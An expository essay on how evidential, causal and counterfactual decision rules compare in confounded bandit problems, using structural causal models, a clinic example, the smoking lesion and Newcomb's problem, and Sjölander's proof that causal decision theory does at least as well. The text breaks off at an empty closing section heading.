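# How evidential, causal and counterfactual decision rules rank in bandit-type choice problems

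## Two decision theories, bandits and three kinds of average

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will bring. Most versions recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They differ in which probabilities they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome given that the agent has taken the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability the outcome would have if an outside intervention fixed the act.

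Statisticians and computer scientists have separately studied choices among options with unknown payoffs, which they call bandit problems. Their work overlaps with decision theory when the reward depends on both the act and something the agent cannot see. For these choices, we can calculate how much each decision rule earns on average and see which earns the most. This requires exact statements of the two theories and some vocabulary from causal modelling.

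### Two ways to value an act

Write A for the act and Y for the reward, which may be money, health or anything else one can put on a scale. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the two theories in a statistician's notation, which with these letters comes to:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[Y | A=a]

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[Y_a]

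E stands for an average. E[Y | A=a] is the average reward among agents who in fact take act a. Y_a is the reward an agent would get if an intervention set the act to a, so E[Y_a] is the average reward if everyone had to take a. Many authors write this as E[Y | do(a)].

An agent can only use its beliefs about these averages, and those beliefs may be wrong. Sjölander, who thinks much of the literature blurs the distinction between the averages and an agent's beliefs about them, gives each agent a separate variable for its own model of the world. When that model is correct, the agent's beliefs about the averages match the population averages.

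In most everyday choices the two formulas pick the same act. Consider a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing depends on studying, so she would be wrong to reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts figures on the case. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, against 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying. These are EDT's figures. If studying itself causes the whole gap between 20% and 90%, they are also CDT's figures, and both theories recommend studying.

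*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the general condition under which the theories agree, which is that events correlate with the act exactly when the act causes them. The condition fails in their example of a choice between picking up a $1 bill and picking up a $100 bill. Someone who learns that a sensible person took the $1 should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. Her taking the $1 is evidence that the stranger is there, but does not cause him to be there.

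In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished an act's value as news from its power to bring about what the agent wants, building on a suggestion Robert Stalnaker made in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls these "auspiciousness" and "efficacy". They often go together, and the dispute is about what to do when they conflict.

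### Bandits and regret

The bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler stands before a row of machines, or arms, each of which pays out at random around an average unknown to the gambler. On every round the gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays. Pulling the arm that has done best so far brings in money now, but pulling another may reveal that it is better. A physician choosing between two treatments for a long line of patients has the same problem. The usual starting points for its study are William Thompson's 1933 paper and Herbert Robbins's 1952 paper.

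Regret, the standard measure of performance, is the expected total from always pulling the best arm minus the gambler's own expected total. Suppose one arm pays a dollar 60% of the time and the other 50%. Over 100 rounds, a gambler who alternates between them can expect $55, while the better arm alone would bring $60. The regret is therefore $5, and it grows by $5 with every further 100 rounds. A gambler who learns will pull the worse arm less and less often, and the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

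"Best arm" here means the arm with the highest average payout when the gambler, or an algorithm, sets the choice. That average is E[Y_a], the quantity in CDT's formula. In an ordinary bandit, people who choose an arm freely do as well on it as people assigned to it by a coin toss, because nothing connects the arm's payout with who plays it. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) studies bandits in which an unseen factor affects both the player's hunch about which arm to pull and the arms' payouts.

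### A causal model of one choice

To say precisely what "unseen factor" and "set the choice" mean, these authors use structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has background variables, which come from outside it with some probability distribution, and a list of equations, each of which computes one further variable from its causes. The equations run one way only, from causes to effects. For a single choice four variables are enough:

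- U, the hidden state: everything that affects the reward, is already fixed before the act, and is out of the agent's sight.
- I, the inclination: the act the agent would take on first impulse. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl speak of a "natural" choice or predilection.
- A, the act.
- Y, the reward.

When agents act of their own accord, without second thoughts, the equations are

I := f_I(U, V)

A := I

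Y := f_Y(A, U)

where V is chance variation that has nothing to do with the reward. The inclination may depend on the hidden state. It touches the reward only by way of the act. Choice problems with this structure are, roughly, the generalized bandits that the comparison of decision rules is about. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which U does not influence I at all.

In this picture, an agent is one draw of the background variables U. Sjölander explicitly identifies a population of agents with the probability distribution over those draws. Two people with different values of U can take the same act and have quite different outcomes.

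An intervention replaces the equation for A with a constant a and leaves every other equation unchanged. The reward for an agent with hidden state u is then f_Y(a, u), which is called the agent's potential outcome under a and written Y_a. Every agent has one potential outcome for each act, but nobody ever sees more than one of them, since an agent takes only one act. If the agent does take a, its reward is Y_a. Statisticians call this assumption consistency, and it connects potential outcomes to data.

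Confounding is present when the hidden state influences both the act and the reward. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl describe physicians who prescribe an expensive drug mostly to their wealthier patients, who eat better and would have recovered anyway. Anyone who compares recovery rates from the physicians' files will overrate the drug, because wealth makes patients more likely to receive it and, through nutrition, more likely to recover. Ronald Fisher argued for assigning treatments at random so that who receives the drug does not depend on wealth.

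### Three averages

With the model in place, one can calculate an act's average reward in three ways. All of them average the same function f_Y(a, u) over hidden states, and they differ only in the weight that each hidden state gets:

Observational mean: E[Y | A=a] = Σ_u P(u | A=a) f_Y(a, u)

Interventional mean: E[Y_a] = Σ_u P(u) f_Y(a, u)

Inclination-specific mean: E[Y_a | I=i] = Σ_u P(u | I=i) f_Y(a, u)

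The observational mean uses the mix of hidden states among agents who choose a, and the interventional mean uses the mix in the whole population. The inclination-specific mean uses the mix among agents who lean towards i, but is calculated as if they all take a, whether or not they were leaning towards it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the "intention-specific counterfactual mean".

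EDT ranks acts by their observational means and CDT by their interventional means. CDT's sum predates this notation. In 1981 David Lewis proposed weighting an act's value under each "dependency hypothesis" by the unconditional probability of that hypothesis. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. Here each hidden state u serves as a dependency hypothesis, because fixing u determines the reward f_Y(a, u) of every act a.

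Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, work through an example of a clinic where the averages differ. Let U be a patient's age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and spread evenly over that range. The physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, those with U at 0.8 or above, and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if U is below 0.4 − Δ. Δ can be any value between 0 and 0.4, and we use 0.1 here. Treatment 0 is therefore never worse for anyone, and patients with U between 0.3 and 0.4 recover only if they receive it.

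Now suppose an adviser cannot see the patients' ages. The clinic's records contain no recoveries under treatment 0, because only patients too old to recover receive it. Under treatment 1 the recovery rate is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. But if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, against 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1, which reverses the order in the records.

Now suppose the adviser still cannot see ages but can ask the physician which treatment he intended to prescribe. This intention is the inclination, and it carries information about age. Among patients for whom the physician intended treatment 1, half would recover on treatment 0 and 37.5% on treatment 1. Among the rest, none would recover on either treatment.

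| Average recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0% | 37.5% |
| Interventional | 40% | 30% |
| Physician inclined to treatment 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Physician inclined to treatment 1 | 50% | 37.5% |

Two relations in this table hold generally. First, the interventional mean is the average of the inclination-specific means, weighted by how common each inclination is: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40% for treatment 0, and 0.8 × 37.5% + 0.2 × 0% = 30% for treatment 1. Second, as long as agents act on their inclinations, the observational mean for a treatment equals the inclination-specific mean for agents who leaned towards it. The people who took a are then the people who leaned towards a, so by consistency E[Y | A=a] equals E[Y_a | I=a]. This is why 37.5% appears for treatment 1 both as the observational mean and in the last row. The observational means therefore don't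 measure how those same agents would have done by going against their inclination.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a causal system into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what one can learn by observation, such as how often Y occurs among those with A=a. Doing covers what happens under an intervention on A. Imagining covers what would have happened in particular cases if A had been different, given what actually happened. The observational mean belongs to seeing, the interventional mean to doing, and the inclination-specific mean to imagining, at least where the inclination can be observed only through the act. For example, asking how the patients who got treatment 1 would have fared on treatment 0 combines a fact about them with a supposition that contradicts it.

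Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, assign the effect of treatment on the treated to this top level. This effect is the average difference that a treatment made to the people who received it, and econometricians have used it since the 1980s. In the clinic, treatment 1 has an effect of 37.5% − 50% = −12.5 percentage points on those who got it, although in the records it looks like the only treatment that works.

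The levels also differ in the data they require. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that an agent can apply EDT after observing what similar agents did when facing the same choice and what they got. To apply CDT, the agent needs to know the effect of an intervention, and the direct way to learn that is a randomized trial. They add an important condition that the experimenter must assign acts from outside the system, so that nothing inside it could have foreseen the assignment and reacted to it.

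Even an ordinary randomized trial is generally too coarse to estimate the inclination-specific mean, because it pools people with different inclinations. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose stopping agents just before they act, recording what they were about to do, and randomizing within each group. This makes "imagining" somewhat less mysterious, because once researchers have recorded the inclination before the act, they can use an experiment to measure what would otherwise be a counterfactual.

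### The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem

The smoking lesion problem is one of two stories that recur throughout the literature on EDT and CDT. It grew out of a real controversy. By the 1950s it was widely known that smokers had much higher rates of cancer, and tobacco companies promoted the idea that a common genetic cause, rather than harm from cigarettes, explained the pattern. In the philosophers' version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980), something like the companies' story is true by stipulation. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking itself does no harm. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer at $1,000,000.

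| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In the causal model, the hidden state is the lesion and whatever else determines who falls ill, and the inclination is the urge to smoke. Smoking has the higher interventional mean, by exactly $1,000, because intervening on smoking does not change the cancer rate. The observational means depend on how strongly the lesion and smoking are correlated, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Let p be the share of smokers with the lesion and q the share of non-smokers with it. The observational mean of refraining is then higher by 980,000 × (p − q) − 1,000 dollars, which is positive once p exceeds q by a little more than a tenth of a percentage point. So with any sizeable correlation, the plain EDT formula recommends refraining and CDT recommends smoking. In Sjölander's looser version, smoking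 may also cause cancer in some agents, so CDT's recommendation depends on the numbers.

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem, which was first published in Nozick (1969), *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a good record has already guessed which the agent will choose. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

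The payoffs are the same four numbers as before, with taking both boxes replacing smoking and a full opaque box replacing good health. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act the agent takes, the observational mean of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. For taking both, it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. The agent's act does not change what is in the boxes, so intervening to make the agent take both yields $1,000 more than intervening to make the agent take one, and CDT recommends taking both.

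With these sums of money, the theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, builds on this to describe versions that someone could actually stage, with a predictor who relies on ordinary statistical patterns. He also specifies conditions that most accounts of the problem leave vague. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent starts to deliberate, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction, and the agent then has ample time to think. The predictor is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. Once the agent supposes a particular choice, nothing she knows about herself, such as a first leaning towards one box, should change her estimate of that accuracy. She plays only once and has no reputation to build.

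MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem as a causal graph by adding a predisposition to take one box or two, which influences both the agent's decision and the predictor's guess. The predisposition confounds act and reward just as the lesion does. But changing how people make decisions doesn't affect whether they have the lesion, while it might change the guess of a predictor who studies how people decide.

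## When a choice can be written as a bandit, and how rules are compared

In a generalized bandit, the way people decide affects their outcomes only through the actions they take. This condition holds in the smoking lesion but may fail in Newcomb's problem, and the ranking of decision rules depends on whether it holds.

### From hidden state to reward

"Generalized bandit" is not a standard term. The closest published definition is Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's bandit with unobserved confounders, in which an unobserved variable determines both how well each arm pays and which arm the player is inclined to choose. Players left alone follow that inclination, while in an experiment a strategy based on past pulls and payouts picks the arm. In both cases, the arm and the unobserved variable together determine whether the player wins. A generalized bandit keeps this structure but allows any number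 as a reward and lets the strategy depend on the player's inclination.

One round has four steps:

1. Nature draws the hidden state U.
2. The hidden state, with some chance variation V, produces an inclination: I := f_I(U, V).
3. A decision rule d turns the information Z that the agent has into an act: A := d(Z).
4. The act and the hidden state fix the reward: Y := f_Y(A, U).

Acting on impulse is one such rule, which sets the act to the inclination (A := I). EDT and CDT ignore the inclination and compute an act from the agent's beliefs about averages. A rule may also be random, such as choosing the act by coin toss.

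Z cannot contain the hidden state itself or anything the act causes. Within those limits, what Z contains can matter more than how the agent reasons. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee therefore include the "policy space", a list of what each decision may depend on, in the definition of a decision problem. In one of their examples, a doctor treats a patient in two stages. The patient's initial condition is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is good only if the second treatment, also coded 0 or 1, differs from it. A rule that uses the initial condition succeeds every time, while the best rule that uses only a later condition, unrelated to the initial one, succeeds half the time.

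The ordinary bandit fits the four steps once we decide where the randomness enters. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a bandit as an environment that offers no observations and in which the next reward depends only on the last act. A slot machine pays out at random, but step 4 has no randomness, so U has to include what every arm would pay on this pull, including the arms the gambler doesn't pull. Bandit research generally assumes that these unobserved payoffs exist, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) defines only the reward the agent actually gets, and one of its aims is to do without the rewards of untaken options. Without those rewards, the interventional mean is undefined, because it averages over what people would have got from acts they did not take.

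EDT and CDT differ in how they treat the arrow from hidden state to act. Leonard Savage's classical decision theory starts from a given probability distribution over outcomes for each act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that Savage's theory does not specify which distribution to use when a hidden state influences both act and outcome. The theory works as EDT with the distribution conditional on the act, and as CDT with the distribution under an intervention.

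### Swap the rule and hold the act fixed

To state the central requirement exactly, the model needs a variable for the way the agent decides. Sjölander adds one, D, for the decision theory that the agent follows. Together with the agent's model of the world, and whatever else moves the agent, it produces the act. His Assumption 2 says that the decision theory has no direct causal effect on utility. He writes it U(a,d) = U(a), with U for utility. With Y for the reward it becomes

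Y_{a,d} = Y_a for every act a and every rule d.

The left side is the reward an agent would get if interventions set the act to a and the rule to d. The right side is the reward the agent would get if only the act were set to a. The two must be equal for each agent, not just on average.

We can test a problem by changing an agent's decision rule while keeping her act the same, and letting everything else happen as it would under the new rule. If her reward changes, the problem is not a generalized bandit.

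A choice between the arms of a slot machine can be written as a bandit because a given pull pays the same whether the gambler picked the arm by calculation or by horoscope.

The clinic from the previous section also passes. A patient whose rescaled age is 0.35 recovers under treatment 0 but not under treatment 1. He recovers whether the adviser gives treatment 0 to everybody or overrules the physician only in his case. The clinic would fail if patients did better because they believed a doctor had picked the treatment specially for them, since recovery would then also depend on how the treatment was chosen.

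In the smoking lesion problem, a woman who has the lesion and smokes has the same chance of cancer whatever led her to smoke. Sjölander's diagram of the problem represents this by routing every causal path from the decision theory to the reward through the act. He adds that the requirement would still hold if the lesion influenced which decision theory people adopt. Followers of one theory would then be sicker than followers of another, but switching a woman to another theory would not change whether she has the lesion.

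A problem can fail to be a bandit without anything as exotic as Newcomb's predictor. Sjölander imagines that following CDT makes people excessively introspective and so less happy, whatever they end up doing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical case, in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it is using that day, so they treat it the same way on both. Careful days presumably bring fewer accidents and tolerably longer journeys. Now suppose the manufacturer puts many such cars on the road and has them drive carefully every day. Other drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears. The same act, driving carefully on a given day,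 now brings a lower reward because the car is following a different rule.

Bell and colleagues therefore generalize the bandit differently. They use the word for any decision process with a single state, and they let the reward depend on both the act taken and the agent's policy, meaning its probabilities of taking each act. Standard reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, instead assumes that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

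Applying the test takes more than a causal graph of hidden state, act and outcome. Everitt and colleagues use a single graph for Newcomb's problem and for a variant of the smoking lesion, in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. In both, the hidden state influences the act and the outcome. The kitten problem passes because changing the agent's decision rule doesn't change whether it has the parasite. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. If we hold that content fixed while swapping rules, the reward depends on the act alone and the problem seems to pass. But a predictor who studies how people decide might have filled the box differently for an agent with a different rule. The test must therefore let everything except the act change when the rule is swapped, and U in a generalized bandit must be something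 the rule cannot change.

MacDermott and colleagues show the difference by giving the decision rule its own node in the graph, with an arrow to the decision. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the rule also influences the prediction. Intervening on the decision cuts it off from the rule and does not change the prediction, whereas intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction. Newcomb's problem, drawn this way, therefore fails the test.

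### What a rule earns if everyone follows it

Sjölander gives two reasons against judging EDT by the observational mean of the act it recommends and CDT by the interventional mean. First, these means measure the value of acts, not of the theories that lead people to choose them. Second, this approach would judge each theory by its own standard, when a comparison needs a common one.

He proposes to take the position of a legislator or public official who could influence how people decide, for instance through education, and who wants to know which decision theory to promote. The measure is E(U(d)), or E[Y_d] with Y for the reward, which is the average reward if an intervention made the whole population follow rule d. In a generalized bandit it equals

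E[Y_d] = Σ_{u,v} P(u, v) f_Y(A_d(u, v), u)

where A_d(u, v) is the act that rule d produces in an agent with hidden state u and chance variation v. The rule appears in the formula only inside the act, which is Assumption 2 at work. For a rule that makes everyone take act a, the sum reduces to the interventional mean E[Y_a].

In the clinic, giving everyone treatment 0 scores 40% and giving everyone treatment 1 scores 30%. Following the physician's intention also scores 30%, because 37.5% of the 80% who get treatment 1 recover and none of the other 20% do. A lottery that matches the physicians' proportions, giving treatment 1 to a random 80% of patients and treatment 0 to the rest, scores 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%.

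So a lottery can assign each treatment as often as the physicians do and still get different results. Here it does slightly better than they do, because they reserve treatment 0 for patients who are too old to benefit. A lottery can also do worse. In another version of the clinic, described by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, physicians give each treatment to half their patients, and the patients recover at a rate of 0.5 + α, for some positive α. A program that copies the physicians by tossing a fair coin achieves only 0.5 + 0.5α, because its choices, unlike theirs, don't depend on anything about the patient.

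For the same reason, the earnings of people who already follow a rule are a poor guide to what the rule would earn if everyone followed it. Go back to the smoking lesion, with no harm from smoking itself, and suppose that half the population has the lesion. Let 90% of those with the lesion and 10% of those without it follow CDT and smoke, while everyone else follows EDT and refrains. With the payoffs and cancer rates given earlier, the averages are:

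| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Present followers of the theory | $109,000 | $892,000 |
| Whole population, if everyone followed it | $501,000 | $500,000 |

Current CDT followers are on average $783,000 poorer than EDT followers. They lose $784,000 because they have the lesion more often, and gain $1,000 from smoking. Yet converting everyone to CDT would leave people $1,000 richer on average than converting everyone to EDT.

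E[Y_d] is also the reward an individual should expect from following d, if she knows nothing that sets her apart from the rest of the population. If she does know something, such as her own inclination, the population average may no longer be the right figure for her. Sjölander considers only agents who act independently of each other, so the framework does not cover crowding, as when a policy sends every driver down the same road.

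### Acts that dominate and rules that dominate

Philosophers often argue for an act by dominance. Act a dominates act b, state by state, if its outcome f_Y(a, u) is at least as high as f_Y(b, u) in every hidden state u and higher in at least one. Treatment 0 dominates treatment 1 in the clinic, and smoking dominates refraining in the lesion problem.

In many bandits, no act dominates. Suppose the two slot machines that pay a dollar 60% and 50% of the time pay independently. Only the worse machine would have paid on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of rounds. "Always play the first machine" is still the better rule, because rules are compared by their average payoff, E[Y_d].

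State-by-state dominance also depends on what one counts as a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, who must decide separately whether to cooperate. Each twin is better off not cooperating whatever the other does, so not cooperating dominates if the other's choice is the state. But because the twins think alike, the expected reward is higher conditional on cooperating than on not cooperating.

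Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance cannot decide between theories, because each way of imagining an alternative act gives its own definition of dominance. For example, if "a dominates b" meant that a has the higher expected reward conditional on being taken, refraining would dominate smoking in the lesion problem. They prefer to judge theories by how much utility each tends to achieve in practice. This could mean either what a theory's present followers get or what everyone would get if they all followed it, and the two measures lead to opposite verdicts in the table above.

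Decision rules can also dominate each other, in a different sense. One rule dominates another over a class of problems if it earns at least as much on average in every problem in the class and more in at least one. The claim has to specify the class because a rule may do well in one kind of problem and badly in another. For example, Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the money evidential theorists win in Newcomb problems does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalize.

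### Correct beliefs

Even in a generalized bandit, the definitions of EDT and CDT alone don't determine which ranks higher. Under both theories agents act on their beliefs, so someone who follows the better theory with false beliefs can do worse than someone who follows the worse theory with lucky ones. Suppose an adviser at the clinic follows CDT but mistakes the records for the results of a randomized trial. She gives everyone treatment 1, and 30% recover. Her colleague follows EDT but has a copy of the records with the treatment labels swapped. He gives everyone treatment 0, and 40% recover.

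Sjölander excludes such cases with his Assumption 1, which is that agents following EDT have correct beliefs about the observational means and agents following CDT have correct beliefs about the interventional means. His own proposal, personal decision theory (PDT), tells each agent to choose the act that is best for that agent rather than for the population. He assumes that agents following PDT know what they themselves would get from each act. Under both assumptions, he proves that agents following CDT earn at least as much as those following EDT, and that agents following PDT earn at least as much as those following any other theory.

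Assumption 1 allows agents to be wrong about some things. An EDT agent, for example, may be badly wrong about interventional means, which she never uses. Sjölander finds this reasonable because people are likely to think harder about the quantities their theory needs. As a result, agents who follow different theories start with very different amounts of knowledge. A PDT agent starts with the most, since she needs facts about a single person that no experiment could fully reveal. The ranking does not account for how hard it would be to find these things out.

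Sjölander admits that the condition on EDT has a "touch of circularity". Under EDT, people should choose based on the average rewards of those who have chosen, which seems to require that the choices already exist. He answers that the agent's model comes first and causes the act, and that the facts may then turn out to match the model.

Once an official has imposed EDT on everyone, however, the recorded averages may well differ from the rewards people actually get. In the table's population, the recorded average reward for refraining is $892,000. When everyone refrains, the refrainers include all the people with the lesion, and the average falls to $500,000. Smoking no longer has an observational mean, because nobody smokes. Everitt and colleagues avoid this second difficulty by requiring the agent's model to give every act a positive probability, since one cannot condition on an act that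 has none.

Assumption 1 must therefore be about the population before the official stepped in. A defender of EDT could fairly reply that an agent who knows about the new policy should use figures from people in her own situation. If a few of them still smoked by accident, and the accidents were unrelated to the lesion, smoking would not be evidence of the lesion and EDT would recommend smoking.

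## Why causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory

Sjölander proves that CDT earns at least as much as EDT by showing first that each theory makes everybody take the same act, and then that CDT selects the best act for everybody to take.

### Two short proofs

By Theorem 1, EDT and CDT are both constant rules, meaning that each makes every agent in the population take the same act. The theorem relies on Assumption 1, about correct beliefs.

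Suppose an official switches everyone to EDT. Each agent then takes the act with the highest expected reward in her own model. Because her model is correct, these expected rewards are the population's observational means. The means describe the whole population, so they are the same for old and young patients, and for people with and without the lesion. Everyone therefore takes the same act. The same argument applies to CDT, with interventional means in place of observational ones.

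The proof assumes that one act ranks highest, so ties need separate treatment. Suppose half of all patients have one strain of a disease and half have another, and each of two drugs cures a different strain. Either drug would cure 50% of patients if everyone took it, so CDT ranks them equally. If patients chose by hunch, anywhere from none to all of them might recover, depending on how well their hunches matched their strains. The theorem therefore holds only if everyone breaks ties in the same way, for instance by taking the first act on a list.

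Theorem 2 says that no constant rule beats CDT:

E[Y_CDT] ≥ E[Y_d] for every constant rule d.

Write A(d) for the act that an agent would take under rule d. The proof then goes as follows.

1. Y_d = Y_{A(d),d}. If the official imposes rule d and also forces each agent to take the act that d would have led to anyway, nothing changes. This is consistency again.
2. Y_{A(d),d} = Y_{A(d)}. By Assumption 2, the rule affects the reward only through the act, so we can drop it.
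3. If d makes everyone take act a, then E[Y_d] = E[Y_a].
4. CDT makes everyone take the act with the highest interventional mean, so E[Y_CDT] is the largest of the E[Y_a] and at least as high as any other.

Since EDT is a constant rule, it can't do better than CDT. The proof holds for any number of acts and any pattern of confounding. The two theories tie unless they pick different acts with different interventional means, in which case CDT does strictly better. Such problems exist, so CDT dominates EDT over the class of generalized bandits with correct beliefs.

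Step 4 is close to true by definition because, for constant rules, the official measures success by the quantity that CDT maximises. An evidentialist might complain that this measure unfairly favours CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but concede that its formula has a natural rationale, since it seems reasonable to judge how well off you would be after taking an act by considering only the worlds in which you take it. But in a bandit the official can count recoveries. If everyone in the clinic gets treatment 1, 30% of patients recover, even though the rate in the old records is 37.5%.

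### What EDT costs in the clinic

Park and Lee use the clinic to show how confounding reverses a ranking. In their notation, η is the amount by which treatment 1 lowers the age limit for recovery, which was 0.1 in the earlier figures. An EDT adviser with correct beliefs chooses treatment 1, which has the better record, and a CDT adviser chooses treatment 0. The EDT adviser's patients recover at a rate of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the CDT adviser's patients.

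The gap of 37.5 percentage points in the records is the net result of two opposing differences. The patients who got treatment 1 did 12.5 points worse than they would have done on treatment 0. But they were also much younger, and half of them would have recovered on treatment 0, compared with none of the oldest fifth. Under EDT, this whole 50-point advantage counts in favour of treatment 1.

The loss can be much larger. In the records, the recovery rate is 0.5 − 1.25η under treatment 1 and 0% under treatment 0. The rate under treatment 1 is above zero for every η between 0 and 0.4, so EDT always recommends treatment 1 and loses η. With η = 0.39, the recorded recovery rate under treatment 1 is only 1.25%, but the EDT adviser still gives everyone treatment 1, and 1% of patients recover when 40% could have.

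The EDT adviser has her averages exactly right, so none of this comes from bad data. A CDT adviser can be less accurate and still choose treatment 0, as long as each of her estimates is within 5 points of the truth. More generally, if one CDT adviser chooses for everyone and each of her estimates of the interventional means is within e of the truth, her choice falls short of the best constant rule by at most 2e. This is because she overrates the act she picks by at most e and underrates the best act by at most e.

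### Rules outside the theorem

Theorem 2 compares CDT only with constant rules, but it extends to lotteries that use the same probabilities for everyone. Such a lottery's expected payoff is a weighted average of the interventional means, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. This is why the clinic's lottery scored between the two constant rules.

The proof fails for rules that prescribe different acts to different agents in a way that depends on the hidden state. In the disease with two strains, CDT cures half the patients. A physician whose hunches always matched the strain would cure all of them, and one whose hunches were always wrong would cure none. Step 3 fails in both cases because the patients who get a drug are no longer a representative sample of the population. So CDT need not beat rules that vary with the agent, such as those that use the agent's own inclination.

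### Whose averages?

The two theories also differ in how much their inputs depend on other people's choices. The observational means used by evidential decision theory can change with how people have been choosing, while the interventional means used by causal decision theory stay the same. In the clinic example with η = 0.1, the observational means can change if the physicians give treatment 0 to a different fifth of the patients, even if the patients and treatments themselves stay the same.

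| Who gets treatment 0 | Recovery rate in the records, treatment 0 | Recovery rate in the records, treatment 1 | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest fifth | 0% | 37.5% | Treatment 1 |
| A random fifth | 40% | 30% | Treatment 0 |
| The youngest fifth | 100% | 12.5% | Treatment 0 |

CDT chooses treatment 0 every time. EDT chooses well or badly depending on the habits of physicians whose patients have already gone home.

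This makes it harder to say what a correct belief is for an EDT agent. Sjölander's answer to the charge of circularity explains how a model can come before the act and still turn out to be true. But it doesn't settle which reference population's choices and results the model should describe.

The population used to compute the observational means cannot be everyone after the official has imposed EDT, because nobody then gets treatment 0 and its observational mean is undefined. Paul Christiano had earlier given a basic argument for EDT, but in *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible* (2018) he counts this kind of difficulty as an important argument for CDT.

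A few exceptions to the policy would make the average for treatment 0 defined, but its value would depend on who the exceptions were. Suppose 1% of patients still get treatment 0, all of them from the oldest fifth because their physicians refuse to change. None of them recover, compared with 30.3% of everyone else, so EDT stays with treatment 1. If clerical errors had instead picked the 1% at random, 40% of them would recover, compared with 30% of the rest, and EDT would switch to treatment 0. The average for treatment 0 would stay at 0% in the first case and 40% in the second however rare the exceptions became, as long as some remained.

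The averages therefore have to come from a population in which people take both acts, such as the one before the official stepped in. Sjölander notes that in the smoking lesion problem, if the lesion affects neither which theory people follow nor how they picture the world, it can influence smoking in that population only among people who follow neither EDT nor CDT. This is because followers of either theory act only on their theory and their picture of the world. An EDT agent who takes smoking as a sign of the lesion is therefore using figures generated by people who she knows decide differently from her.

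Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, describes a case in which smoking is bad news even though everyone follows EDT. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else likes smoking slightly and fears cancer a great deal. Given their preferences, all the carriers are right to smoke, even according to EDT. Suppose a woman lacks the gene but doesn't know whether she has it. If she refrains, she can be confident that she is not a carrier, so according to EDT she should refrain.

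In this story EDT is no longer a constant rule. Carriers smoke and others refrain, because each agent applies EDT to her own desires, whereas Sjölander's version uses the population's average reward. Theorem 1 therefore fails. CDT still does better, since smoking causes no harm here and everybody at least slightly prefers it. The story also requires that people not know how badly they want a cigarette. Schwarz sees no good reason why a rational agent must fully know her desires, though he is not fully convinced that the scenario is coherent.

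### The evidentialist's reply

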